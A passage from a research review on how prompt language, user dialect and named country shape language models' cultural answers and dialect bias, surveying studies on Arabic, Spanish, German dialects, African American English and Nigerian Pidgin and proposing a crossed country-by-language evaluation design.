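| Arabic items | 71.6% | 70.2% |

Arabic items lowered the share by an average of 29.5 percentage points. Arabic instructions lowered it by only 3.9 points, which could be chance. Translating the description of the person into the user's language made little difference when the question stayed in English.

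The wording of particular items may be responsible. When asked in English whether employees should never break an organisation's rules, JEV agreed more strongly when answering as a Saudi than as an American. In Arabic, the difference almost disappeared. The researchers used only one official translation, so they can't tell whether Arabic itself or a few of the translator's choices caused this. A second, independent translation would be an inexpensive way to find out.

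Using Arabic alone did not make JEV answer like its Saudi personas. When no persona was described, JEV's default profile was closer to its American personas than to its Saudi ones in 15 of 16 combinations of language and set-up. Switching from English to Arabic moved the default profile in the Saudi direction on only one of the six dimensions in the main set-up, and on three or four in the others. Random changes would move it in that direction on three dimensions on average.

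JEV is an unusual model, and Hofstede's scores come from samples that differ in date and composition, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Saudi Arabia and the United States also have different main languages, so the study can show that Arabic weakens the contrast between them, but not how it affects the contrast between Saudi Arabia and Egypt.

### Why an earlier study found that Arabic helps

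AlKhamissi and colleagues reported in 2024 that models fit a country better when prompted in its main language. They took 303 Egyptians from the World Values Survey and matched each with an American of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status. Four models answered 30 questions as each person, in English and in Arabic. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for near misses.

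Prompting in Arabic improved the fit with Egyptians by 3.1 points for GPT-3.5, 3.3 for AceGPT, which had extra training in Arabic, and 1.5 for mT0-XXL. It lowered the fit by 3.3 points for Llama 2, which had learned mostly from English text. For mT0-XXL, the gain became a loss when only exact matches counted. These effects are about as small as the losses that Zahraei and colleagues measured in Arabic, but most are gains.

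Both results could be right, because AlKhamissi and colleagues included only one Arabic-speaking country. In the invented example below, a model estimates the average answer, on a scale from one to ten, in two countries that share a language.

| | Country A | Country B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | 3 | 6 | – |
| Model, prompted in English | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Model, prompted in the shared language | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |

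Prompting in the shared language moves both estimates to 4. A study of country A alone would find that the error for A has halved, and would miss that the average error across both countries has grown and that the model no longer distinguishes them. If Arabic prompts move answers towards a general idea of Arab opinion, accuracy could likewise improve for Egypt and worsen for other Arab countries. Comparing Egypt's scores with those of other Arab countries, in both languages, would test this.

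The choice of questions also favoured a positive result. AlKhamissi and colleagues excluded every case where an Egyptian and the matching American gave the same answer. This is sensible for studying how well models tell the two countries apart, but it leaves only cases where moving away from an American answer is likely to help.

Language ability probably explains part of the disagreement, since the one model that got worse was trained on little Arabic. It cannot explain all of it, because nearly all the models that Zahraei and colleagues tested lost accuracy, even though most are newer and many handle Arabic better than GPT-3.5 did.

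Eriksson and colleagues' results are consistent with both studies. Prompting in local languages modestly improved their models' performance across 16 societies, most of which did not share a language with another society in the comparison, but it did not help the models distinguish Algeria from Saudi Arabia. A language can thus help a model infer a broad region without identifying a country in it. This may be partly because the Arabic prompts in these studies were in Standard Arabic, not in the national dialects that AlKhamissi and colleagues had suggested as a remedy.

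## How a user's dialect changes a model's answers

Someone in Casablanca who asks a chatbot for advice may well write in Moroccan Arabic instead of Standard Arabic, and so reveal roughly where they are from without naming a country. If they ask whether to let a colleague pay for lunch, the dialect could affect whether the model interprets the Moroccan words correctly, whether it replies in Moroccan or Standard Arabic, whether it treats the writer as poor or uneducated, and whether it bases its advice on what Moroccans consider polite. Researchers often call all four effects "dialect bias", but a model can do well on one and badly on another, and only the last concerns whose norms the model applies.

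### Knowing regional words

The most detailed test of regional vocabulary is in Spanish. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) used a database of words for 934 things, in which local linguists had marked each country's predominant words. For a car, they marked only *coche* in Spain, but *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche* in Argentina.

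Kawasaki questioned ten models in two formats, both of which tell the model that it comes from a particular country. The yes-no format asks whether it usually uses a certain word for a certain thing, and half of the correct answers are yes. Its score, F1, is high only if the model accepts most of the correct words and few of the wrong ones. The multiple-choice format lists between two and twenty words and asks for all those the model would use. Its score starts from the overlap between the model's choices and the linguists' (the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either), and then corrects for luck:

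score = (overlap − overlap expected by chance) / (1 − overlap expected by chance)

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-4o had the best multiple-choice score, at only 0.35. The table gives GPT-4o's results for six countries, with the amount of Spanish web text from each country and the distance between that country's vocabulary and Spain's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

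| Country | Web text, billions of tokens | Distance from Spain | Yes-no score | Multiple-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 48.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Argentina | 12.8 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Mexico | 10.8 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Chile | 6.6 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Colombia | 4.9 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

Spain came first for eight of the ten models in the yes-no format and nine in the multiple-choice format. Chile came last for every model in the multiple-choice format.

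Yes-no scores were generally more closely associated with how much web text a country has, and multiple-choice scores with how much its vocabulary differs from Spain's. Equatorial Guinea, for example, came last on yes-no questions but third on multiple-choice questions, averaged over all ten models. It has very little web text, but its vocabulary is relatively close to Spain's, so a model can pick many of the right words from a list by answering as if the country were Spain. These associations are tentative because they are based on only 21 countries.

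Neither the amount of web text nor the distance from Spain's vocabulary explains Chile's low scores. Chile has the fourth-largest amount of web text. The vocabularies of Colombia and Costa Rica are further from Spain's than Chile's is, yet both countries scored nearly twice as high as Chile in the multiple-choice format. GPT-4o's yes-no score was at least 0.61 for every country except Chile. Such an abrupt drop may partly reflect how the linguists labelled Chilean words, and Kawasaki lists errors in the database as a possible source of differences between countries.

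The yes-no format measures more than vocabulary. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 1.5% of the correct words and scored zero for 15 countries, but it did clearly better than chance on multiple choice. Perhaps it avoided claiming to come from Bolivia and use Bolivian words.

### Replying in the user's variety

Early evidence on how models reply to different varieties comes from English. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties and counted the words and grammatical features typical of each variety in the messages and the replies. Replies to Americans contained 78% as many American features as the messages did. The figure was 72% for British English, 16% for Indian English and 2% for Jamaican English. British spelling appeared in 59% of the Indian messages but only about 9% of the replies to them.

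Native speakers then rated replies to messages in their own variety. They rated replies to the other eight varieties as 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than replies to American and British English, though also about 10% more respectful. Asking GPT-3.5 to imitate the user's style made its replies 9% more stereotyping. GPT-4's imitations showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but raters found them 18% more stereotyping.

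These comparisons are not tightly controlled. The American and British messages came from Reddit, the Indian and Nigerian ones from letters and the Singaporean ones from text messages, so the topics differed. Each group also rated only its own variety, and some groups may be stricter than others. Most of the raters were in Europe or North America, including many who spoke varieties from elsewhere.

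*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why imitation goes wrong. Linguists and other native speakers judged which features of their variety people use and which a chatbot should use. They rejected up to 90% of the grammatical features in a standard reference database as unsuitable for a chatbot, depending on the variety. Other native speakers of six varieties then compared restrained replies, which used local words, local spelling and only the approved grammar, with replies that also copied users' grammar. They preferred the restrained reply in 81% of pairs and the fuller imitation in 4%. An Irish user may therefore want a chatbot to use Irish vocabulary but not all of the grammar that Irish people use.

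Models fall back on standard Arabic in conversation, as they do in translation. According to *AL-QASIDA* (2024), this accounted for most of their failures to write in the requested dialect, although they understood dialects better than they wrote them.

None of this shows whose norms the replies follow, since a reply full of Nigerian expressions can still assume American customs.

### The matched-guise method

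Linguists have long known that people judge speakers by their dialect. To separate these judgments from reactions to what a speaker says, they use the matched-guise method, which presents the same content in two languages or dialects. In the classic 1960 version, by the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues, bilingual speakers recorded a passage in both languages, and listeners rated the voices without knowing that the same people had made both recordings. In a later American study, one man telephoned landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, he got far fewer appointments to view a flat when he spoke African American or Chicano English.

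Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method to language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One says "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy". They also used unpaired tweets in the two varieties, which are less controlled but more realistic, with broadly similar results. The association between a word and the dialect is

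association = log P(word | dialect text) − log P(word | standard text)

A positive value means that the dialect makes the word more likely. No prompt mentioned race.

The models associated African American English with words such as "ignorant" and "lazy", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. When the prompts named African Americans explicitly, the same models' associations were much more positive, particularly those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Training on human feedback had improved the models' statements about African Americans without clearly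 changing their responses to the dialect.

Poor comprehension probably does not explain these results, because larger models predicted African American English more accurately than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

### German dialects and later tests

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. They took 350 texts from Wikipedia editions in seven regional varieties, among them Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German, and paired each with a standard German translation. The prompt presented the two versions as the work of Writer A and Writer B. In one task, the model assigned adjectives to the writers. In the other, it wrote a short profile of each and then made a decision, such as which writer should visit the farmworkers' stall at a careers fair and which should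 visit the psychiatrists' stall.

Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. On decisions about education, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, meaning it gave the dialect writer the less educated option about 19 times out of 20. Germans often regard dialect speakers as friendly, but several models associated them with unfriendly adjectives.

Bui and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply reacting to text that looked wrong. They altered about half the words in the standard texts with typing errors or random words. The models were more biased against dialect than against this altered text, except on friendliness. Larger models were again usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

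Scores close to 1 exaggerate how strongly a model favours standard speakers. The model has to give one option to each writer, so even a slight lean, if consistent, produces a score near the maximum. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets in African American and standard English on 12 traits, either separately or in pairs. The gap in ratings between the dialects was larger when the models saw both versions together. A recruiter who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more biased results than one who asks it to score each application separately. Training a model to give both versions the same score reduced the gap on some traits, but not reliably for side-by-side ratings.

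Both studies found that naming the dialect usually increased the bias, whereas in the 2024 study naming the racial group produced more favourable descriptions. These results are compatible because developers have worked hard to stop models from disparaging racial groups and have probably paid less attention to people who write in a dialect such as Bavarian.

### Two varieties from one country

A comparison within Nigeria is more relevant to national norms, because Nigerians use both a prestigious standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which many people look down on. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) gave ten open models 260 sentences in these two varieties and in African American and standard American English, and had the models judge the speakers as possible tenants, neighbours or roommates.

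Compared with standard American English, Pidgin made unfavourable words about 20% more likely for tenants and more than doubled the probability of "foreign" for neighbours. Nigerian Standard English made unfavourable words less likely than American English did in all three roles, so association with Nigeria alone does not explain the models' responses. A test that averaged the two varieties into one "Nigerian English" score could find almost no bias.

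Abdullah and Orji's figures do not support their claim that the models become less favourable to speakers of Nigerian Standard English when the relationship is closer, such as that between neighbours. The average they cite combines favourable and unfavourable words, and it is negative mainly because the unfavourable words became less likely, which benefits the speaker.

Part of the Pidgin effect may also be confusion. Pidgin was nearly three times as hard for the models to predict as American English, and it made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for roommates, whereas a stereotype should raise one and lower the other. The effects were also small, only modestly larger than those of swapping trivial details such as a favourite colour. A language model produced the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

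### Does the advice follow the dialect?

None of these experiments tested the advice a model gives, so they cannot show whether it applies the norms of the dialect's speakers. A direct test would be to ask a model the same moral or safety question in, for example, Standard, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. No published study appears to have done this in a way that separates the norms a model applies from how well it understands each dialect.

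*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how a user's dialect changes a model's answers. It tests models on everyday customs, using 3,471 short conversations from 13 countries, each in both Standard Arabic and the local dialect. The model chooses the culturally appropriate next line from three options. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the twelve models tested.

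| Model | Standard | Dialect | Standard, country named | Dialect, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 93.9 | 95.0 | 93.9 |
| Hala 9B | 77.9 | 73.3 | 82.0 | 76.3 |
| SILMA 9B | 78.3 | 71.6 | 78.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1 | 60.9 | 71.0 | 64.3 |

The two large models did about equally well in both forms, while the smaller ones in the table scored 4 to 7 points lower in dialect. The dialect reveals the country, which should have helped, but the smaller models' poorer comprehension of it evidently outweighed any benefit.

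A benefit from dialect would be easiest to see in the 1,390 conversations about customs specific to one country. On these, GPT-5 scored 90.8% in Standard Arabic and 92.4% in dialect, close to the 92.7% it scored when the prompt named the country. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve in dialect, so GPT-5's gain may be due to chance.

A more basic limitation is that the test cannot show whether a user's dialect changes a model's answer. Each conversation appears only in its own country's dialect, and the correct reply is the same in both versions, so a model could score perfectly just by understanding the conversation. To show an effect of dialect, the same conversation would have to appear in two dialects, with a different correct reply in each.

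Some Arabic tests would penalise a model for adapting to a user's dialect. Keleg describes a set of more than 8,000 true-or-false statements about "Arabic culture", generated by a GPT model. One statement, that men and women can sit together in cafés, is labelled false. A model that agreed with it when asked in Lebanese Arabic would lose a point for an answer that most people in Beirut would consider obvious.

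### Separating norms from comprehension

A change of dialect can change an answer because the model understands the question less well. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took exam questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and reworded them in other varieties. In Chicano English, three models then missed between 5% and 11% of the questions from MMLU, a general exam set, but less than 1% of the science questions in another set. These figures somewhat overstate the loss because the models had already answered every question correctly, so any rewording, even in standard English, could only lower the score.

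*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) compares the prestigious Arabic of Cairo with Sa'idi Arabic from southern Egypt by changing small features, such as the prefix that marks the future tense. As a control, it also tests versions with meaningless forms of similar length. Four of the five models gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80% of the time. When Cairene ranked first, Sa'idi ranked above the nonsense version in about 90% of cases, so the models recognised it as Arabic. These rankings show which forms are familiar to the models, not their attitudes toward southern Egyptians. Models also tended to answer exam questions less accurately when the questions had Sa'idi rather than Cairene features, though this varied between models.

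An experiment on norms could build on this work by using everyday questions on which surveys show that Egyptians and Moroccans differ, with Egyptians stricter on some and Moroccans stricter on others. Native speakers would write each question in both dialects and in Standard Arabic, leaving out place names, currencies and other clues to the country. The most informative comparison would be between the two dialects, because switching from Standard Arabic to either one also makes a question less formal, and a model may answer informal questions differently whatever the country.

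The table shows two invented questions with answers on a scale from one to ten, where higher means more acceptable.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: Moroccan minus Egyptian average | 5 − 3 = +2 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Model that follows the dialect's country | 4.5 − 3.5 = +1 | 4.5 − 5.5 = −1 |
| Model that understands Moroccan Arabic poorly | 5.5 − 4 = +1.5 | 5.5 − 5 = +0.5 |

The model that follows the dialect's country shifts its answers in the same direction as the surveys on both questions. The model with poor comprehension shifts towards the middle of the scale whenever the question is in Moroccan Arabic, which is the wrong direction on the second question. Judged on the first question alone, it would have seemed even more sensitive to Moroccan norms than the other model.

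Three further checks would make the result more secure:

- The model restates each question in Standard Arabic, and native speakers check that it has understood.
- The researchers add versions with nonsense forms. If these move the answers as much as real dialect does, unfamiliar text is the likely cause.
- The researchers ask in Standard Arabic and name the country. If a model does not distinguish Egypt from Morocco even then, its failure to do so from dialect shows only that it lacks the knowledge.

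The last check matters because four leading models in the study of everyday norms described earlier hardly distinguished Algeria from Saudi Arabia, even when the countries were named.

On safety questions, any difference between dialects in the quality of a model's help would be a fault. Someone who describes a suicide plan in Moroccan Arabic should get the same quality of help as someone who does so in Standard Arabic, whereas the answer to whether it is polite to refuse a second helping may depend on the country.

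### Should a model infer the country?

Oh and colleagues give an example in favour of drawing inferences from a user's dialect. An American who asks a shopping assistant for red pants wants trousers, while a British customer wants underwear. An assistant that had noticed British spelling earlier in the conversation could avoid offering trousers. The same applies to norms, because dialect is a clue to a user's country even when the user doesn't say where they live.

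The main practical objection is that models often guess the user's country wrong. In the same study, the best of 17 models correctly identified which of nine national varieties of English a conversation used about 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English only 33% of the time and called it American almost as often. Models tended to mistake Philippine English for American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British. Guessing the country would therefore often give users the norms of the dominant variety, which they already get. Newer models may do better, and training on labelled conversations greatly improves accuracy.

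How accurate a guess must be depends on how bad large errors are. Suppose that two countries differ by a gap g on some question. A compromise halfway between them is wrong by g/2 for everyone. A model that guesses the country, and is right with probability p, is wrong by nothing or by the whole gap:

average error when guessing = (1 − p) × g

average squared error when guessing = (1 − p) × g²

Guessing gives a lower average error than the compromise if p is above 50%. But if large errors are disproportionately harmful, squared error is the better measure. The compromise has a squared error of g²/4, so by that measure guessing is better only if p is above 75%.

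Even perfect dialect recognition would not guarantee a high enough p, because dialect reveals where someone learned a language, not where they live. If a model recognises a dialect 90% of the time and 80% of its speakers still live in the country, the guess is right about 72% of the time. A Moroccan in Brussels who asks about tenancy law needs Belgian law, though she may prefer Moroccan customs for a question about a family wedding. A Korean who learned English from American teachers may write like an American without sharing any American norms. Keleg points out that the same Arabic speaker may choose Standard Arabic, a local dialect, English or French depending on the situation, so a message in French does not mean its writer has French norms.

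Stereotyping is also a risk, because the words that identify someone as Bavarian or as a speaker of Nigerian Pidgin are the same ones that led models to assign menial jobs or the label "foreign". Even without any hostility, a model that treats every Moroccan as the average Moroccan will misjudge many of them, since views vary more within countries than between them.

Inferring things about a user from dialect is therefore easiest to justify when a mistake does little harm and is easy to notice. A model can reasonably use dialect to work out what a word means and to choose its own spelling and vocabulary. When the answer depends on a country's laws or customs, the model can ask where the user is, or state its assumption ("in Morocco, people usually…") so that the user can correct it. Dialect should not affect how the model assesses a job application or a tenant.

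## Evaluations that score countries separately

Developers of an evaluation can name a country in every prompt or item and score each country separately, instead of inferring a user's country from language or dialect. They still have to decide how to handle languages that several countries share. Some tests pair each language with a single country, while others divide one language among several countries. A less common but more informative design covers every country in every language.

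### One country for each language

*XL-SafetyBench* covers ten pairs of country and language, including the United States with English, Spain with Spanish, India with Hindi and the United Arab Emirates with Arabic. The cultural half of the test has 100 requests per country, each hiding a local mistake inside an ordinary task. For example, a Turkish user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which many Turks find disrespectful. The model gets credit if it points out the problem.

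An AI model with web search proposed the customs and other models filtered them. Two native speakers per country then chose 20 customs and five scenarios for each. All annotators had a university degree and had lived in the country for at least 15 years, and half were co-authors of the paper.

On average, ten leading models detected 69.5% of the hidden mistakes for the United States, 59.8% for South Korea, 47.2% for Spain, 44.1% for the Emirates and 37.7% for India. When the researchers asked about the same customs directly, the average over all countries rose from 49.9% to 83.2%. Models can therefore answer questions about many customs that they fail to apply, so a quiz about customs will overstate how well they serve people. The direct questions were also shorter and simpler, which explains part of the difference.

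The country scores are hard to compare because each country has its own 20 customs, and India's may be more obscure than America's.

The researchers also gave the models the cultural requests in English. Average scores were almost identical, at 47.48% in the local language and 47.54% in English, but these averages cover only seven of the ten countries and combine opposite effects. Models did better in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and better in English for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The researchers suggest this is because much of the commentary on non-European customs is in English. If they had chosen the European grouping in advance, a split this clean would arise by chance about once in 35 times.

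The gain for Spain raises the same doubt as the earlier gain for Egypt under Arabic prompts. Prompting in Spanish may shift models' answers toward norms in Spain, which would not help a user in Mexico. The seven countries did not include the Emirates, so the comparison does not cover Arabic.

The paper acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of country and language, and proposes comparing Spain, Mexico and Argentina in future work. Its results use Spain alone to represent Spanish and the United Arab Emirates, which has roughly a million citizens, to represent Arabic.

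*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), which tests programs that filter harmful requests and answers, makes a similar choice for seven countries in Southeast Asia. It represents Singapore by Tamil, which only a few per cent of Singaporeans mainly speak at home. Filters did worse in Tamil and Burmese than in any other language, so a low score for Singapore may reflect poor handling of Tamil and have little to do with Singapore. Every item also exists in English, Singapore's main working language, and the English versions are probably the better guide to how well a filter handles Singaporean content.

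### Several countries within one language

ArabPref, the set of preferred and discouraged behaviours discussed earlier, divides Arabic by country, covering all 22 members of the Arab League. Liang and colleagues began with 200 aspects of behaviour in 16 categories, such as table manners, dress and dealing with officials. They collected advice from travel blogs, etiquette guides and government travel pages, and added entries from CultureBank, which draws on TikTok and Reddit comments. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn this material into pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviours.

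Forty annotators, two or three for each country, then checked the test items. Of these annotators, 95% lived in their native country, and the rest had lived in the region for more than 15 years. They rejected 15% of the candidate pairs overall, but the rates differed enormously:

| Country | Candidate pairs | Pairs kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 329 | 329 | 0% |
| Jordan | 257 | 254 | 1% |
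| Tunisia | 405 | 317 | 22% |
| Djibouti | 137 | 51 | 63% |
| Somalia | 144 | 32 | 78% |

The travel sources cover only 13 of the 22 countries, and neither Somalia nor Djibouti is among them. Missing sources cannot be the whole explanation, because Oman and Bahrain also lack them and lost only one pair each. Somalia and Djibouti also differ from the other countries in that most people speak Somali or Afar at home, although Arabic is an official language. Without sources, Gemini may have used customs from the Arabian Peninsula that Somalis did not recognise. The annotators did not review the training pairs, so the 488 for Somalia probably contain many similar mistakes.

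Egypt's perfect record is also a little suspicious. Either the sources on Egypt are excellent or its annotators accepted whatever they saw. The researchers did look for batches that annotators had accepted indiscriminately, and they had experts recheck a tenth of the data.

In the multiple-choice questions, one wrong option reverses the local norm, and two describe what people do in other Arab countries. A model with only general information about Arab culture would score about 33%, because it could rule out the reversed option but would have to guess among the other three. GPT-5.4 scored 79.2% in English and 75.9% in Standard Arabic, so it evidently has more specific information than that.

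This seems to conflict with the finding that leading models could hardly tell Algerian from Saudi ratings of everyday behaviour, but the tasks differ. Recognising a country's custom in a list is easier than estimating how strongly its people feel about talking on a bus. Models have also probably read the kind of travel advice that supplied the questions. And the instructions for rewriting the options left the correct answer mostly unchanged while altering the wrong ones, so the wording could reveal which option is correct.

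The researchers removed options that were too similar, so the questions focus on customs that differ between countries. That suits a test of whether models can tell Arab countries apart, but it makes the countries look more different than they are.

ArabCulture relies less on the web. According to *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), it consists of about 3,200 handwritten statements on 12 topics from 13 countries, each with one correct and two incorrect options. The paper adapted models using examples from a single country and measured the change in their overall accuracy. With Jordanian examples, the change ranged from a gain of 34 percentage points to a loss of 13, depending on the model and method. A 34-point gain is implausibly large to come from knowledge of one country's customs, so some models were probably learning how to answer this type of question.

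### The same questions in Spain and Mexico

Scores are hard to compare when the questions differ between countries. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using the same questions everywhere. It covers everyday life in 16 countries and regions, including Spain and Mexico, the United States and the United Kingdom, and South and North Korea. Residents of each place proposed questions, such as what snack preschool children commonly eat, and the researchers dropped any that made sense in only one country. Five people from each place then answered 500 questions, and the models answered them in the local language and in English.

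Scores for GPT-4, the best model at the time, differed by 31.63 percentage points between North and South Korea and by 4.35 points between Spain and Mexico. The gap between Spain and Mexico may be partly chance, since with 500 questions per country it is about one and a half standard errors, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. People's own answers also overlapped more between Spain and Mexico than between most pairs of countries, so a single score for Spanish may hide fairly little about everyday habits of this kind. A single score for Korean would be badly misleading. Evaluators found that many of GPT-4's wrong answers about North Korea reflected a South Korean point of view, and 18% used words that only South Koreans use.

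BLEnD accepts an answer if any of the five residents gave it, and each resident could give up to three answers. This makes questions easier where residents disagree, since more answers count as correct. The rule is sensible for questions about snacks and sports, but it would work badly for norms, because a model could score a point by endorsing something that four out of five people found offensive.

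*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) directly tests contested values. Models had to agree or disagree with 699 statements on immigration, disability, welfare, surrogacy and the rights of gay and transgender people. The statements come mostly from governments, campaign groups and news agencies. Those in English are from Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and those in French are from France and Canada.

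Separate national sources do not by themselves allow a comparison between countries. The table gives the number of statements for the two shared languages.

| Source | Immigration | Disability | Gay and transgender rights | Welfare | Surrogacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, France | 38 | 23 | 47 | 20 | 0 |
| French, Canada | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| English, Australia | 0 | 36 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
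| English, Canada | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 13 |
| English, United Kingdom | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| English, Singapore | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

France and French-speaking Canada share one topic, and Australia and the United Kingdom share none. If a model agreed more often with Australian statements than with British ones, the difference might only reflect more favorable answers about welfare than about surrogacy. The dataset is still useful for finding hidden defaults. For example, one statement describes the law on who is a surrogate child's legal parent without naming a country. One model called it true and cited the United Kingdom as a typical case, while another responded that the answer depends on the jurisdiction.

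Some projects collect regional material and then merge it in the results. *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) gathers 22 Spanish datasets that include the varieties of Spain, Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, but its public ranking has one category for Spanish. Splitting that category by country would not help much, because the datasets test different skills. School and professional examinations are a better starting point because each comes from a known authority. EPFL's *Beyond translation* describes INCLUDE, a collection of 197,000 examination questions in 44 languages, built by a team that EPFL led. The next version is meant to distinguish Belgian, Canadian and Swiss French. However, examinations reflect what officials think people should know and rarely cover what people consider rude.

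An evaluation can also score countries that share a language separately by naming the country in the prompt. In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) asked a small Llama 3 model in English to answer World Values Survey questions as a person from each of 18 countries. They compared its answers with the most common answer in each country. Scores for the nine countries where English is the main or an official language ranged from 60.1 for Kenya to 73.2 for Canada, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Since every prompt was in English, prompt language cannot explain the gap.

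### Crossing country with language

In a crossed design, researchers combine every country with every language. For Spanish, they could ask about Spain, Mexico and Argentina in both Spanish and English, and again with no country named. The following answers to a single question are invented, and rate how acceptable something is from one to ten.

| | Spain | Mexico | Argentina | No country named |
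|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' average | 7 | 4 | 6 | – |
| Model, asked in English | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Model, asked in Spanish | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |

Each column shows the effect of language for one country. Switching to Spanish doesn't change the answer for Spain, moves the answer for Mexico 1.5 points in the wrong direction and makes the answer for Argentina exactly right. Three researchers who each studied only one of these countries would reach different conclusions about whether Spanish helps.

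Reading along a row shows how well the model tells the countries apart. Residents of Spain and Mexico differ by 3 points. The model reproduces 2 of these in English and only 0.5 in Spanish. The difference between these two differences is the interaction of country and language:

interaction = [y(Spain, Spanish) − y(Mexico, Spanish)] − [y(Spain, English) − y(Mexico, English)] = 0.5 − 2 = −1.5

Here y is the model's answer for a given country and language. On questions where Spaniards are more accepting than Mexicans, a negative interaction means that the model distinguishes the two countries less clearly in Spanish than in English. The remedy would then be to change how the model handles Spanish prompts, because it already has the information. If the model had failed to distinguish the countries in English too, it would more likely need better data about Mexico.

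The last column shows the default, which is the model's answer when no country is named. In Spanish, the default is the same as the model's answer for Spain. In English, it matches none of the three, and the researchers would need to add the United States and perhaps Britain to find out which country it fits.

A real test would need a few hundred questions, including some on which Spaniards are stricter, some on which Mexicans or Argentines are stricter, and some on which all three agree. Without the last kind, the test would not penalize a model that exaggerates every national difference. Residents of each country should write a third of the questions. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart could supply more questions, along with representative answers.

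Researchers should vary the dialect as well as the country, asking about each country in all three national varieties of Spanish. If they ask about Mexico only in Mexican Spanish and about Argentina only in Argentine Spanish, they cannot tell whether the model responds to the country's name or to the dialect. Some combinations look artificial, but an Argentine planning a visit to Mexico might well ask about Mexican manners in Argentine Spanish. Four country settings (one naming no country) and four wordings (one in English) make 16 combinations. With 200 questions and five rephrasings of each, a model must give 16,000 short answers.

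English is an imperfect control because much of the English text about Mexico in models' training data comes from Americans. Adding a third language, such as French, would show whether a change comes from dropping Spanish or from using English in particular.

Myung and colleagues already have the four basic combinations for Spain and Mexico, so anyone could calculate the interaction for everyday habits. For norms of conduct, the closest experiment is the comparison of Algeria and Saudi Arabia described earlier.

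The table sets the designs side by side.

| Test | Unit scored | Source of items | Judges | Language of the prompt | What the results show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *XL-SafetyBench* | Country, one per language | AI-assisted web search | 2 per country | The country's language, with English as a side test | Score per country and average |
| Tasawong and colleagues | Language, one per country | Translated safety tests and prompts by residents | 4 per item in one part | Local language and English | English against regional languages, with details by language |
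| ArabPref, by Liang and colleagues | Custom in a named country | Travel and embassy advice, online comments | 2 to 3 per country | Standard Arabic and English | One average over 22 countries |
| BLEnD, by Myung and colleagues | Country or region | Questions by residents | 5 per question and place | Local language and English | Score per place and language |
| CIVICS, by Pistilli and colleagues | Statement from a known country | Official, campaign and news texts | 3 per statement, not recruited by country | Original language and English | Agreement and refusals by model, topic and source |
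| Xu and colleagues | Country | World Values Survey | National survey samples | English | Score per country |
| Crossed design for Spanish | Country in each language and variety | Surveys and questions by residents of all three countries | About 100 per country | Three varieties of Spanish, and English | Score for every combination |

### What two or three judges can settle

For the purpose of deciding norms, ArabPref replaces one arbitrary target for Arabic with 22, since two or three people cannot speak for Egypt. By the calculations in the section on annotators, a comparison of national norms needs around 100 people per country. Even on topics as uncontroversial as food and sport, the most popular answer to a question in BLEnD received an average of only 3.16 votes out of five.

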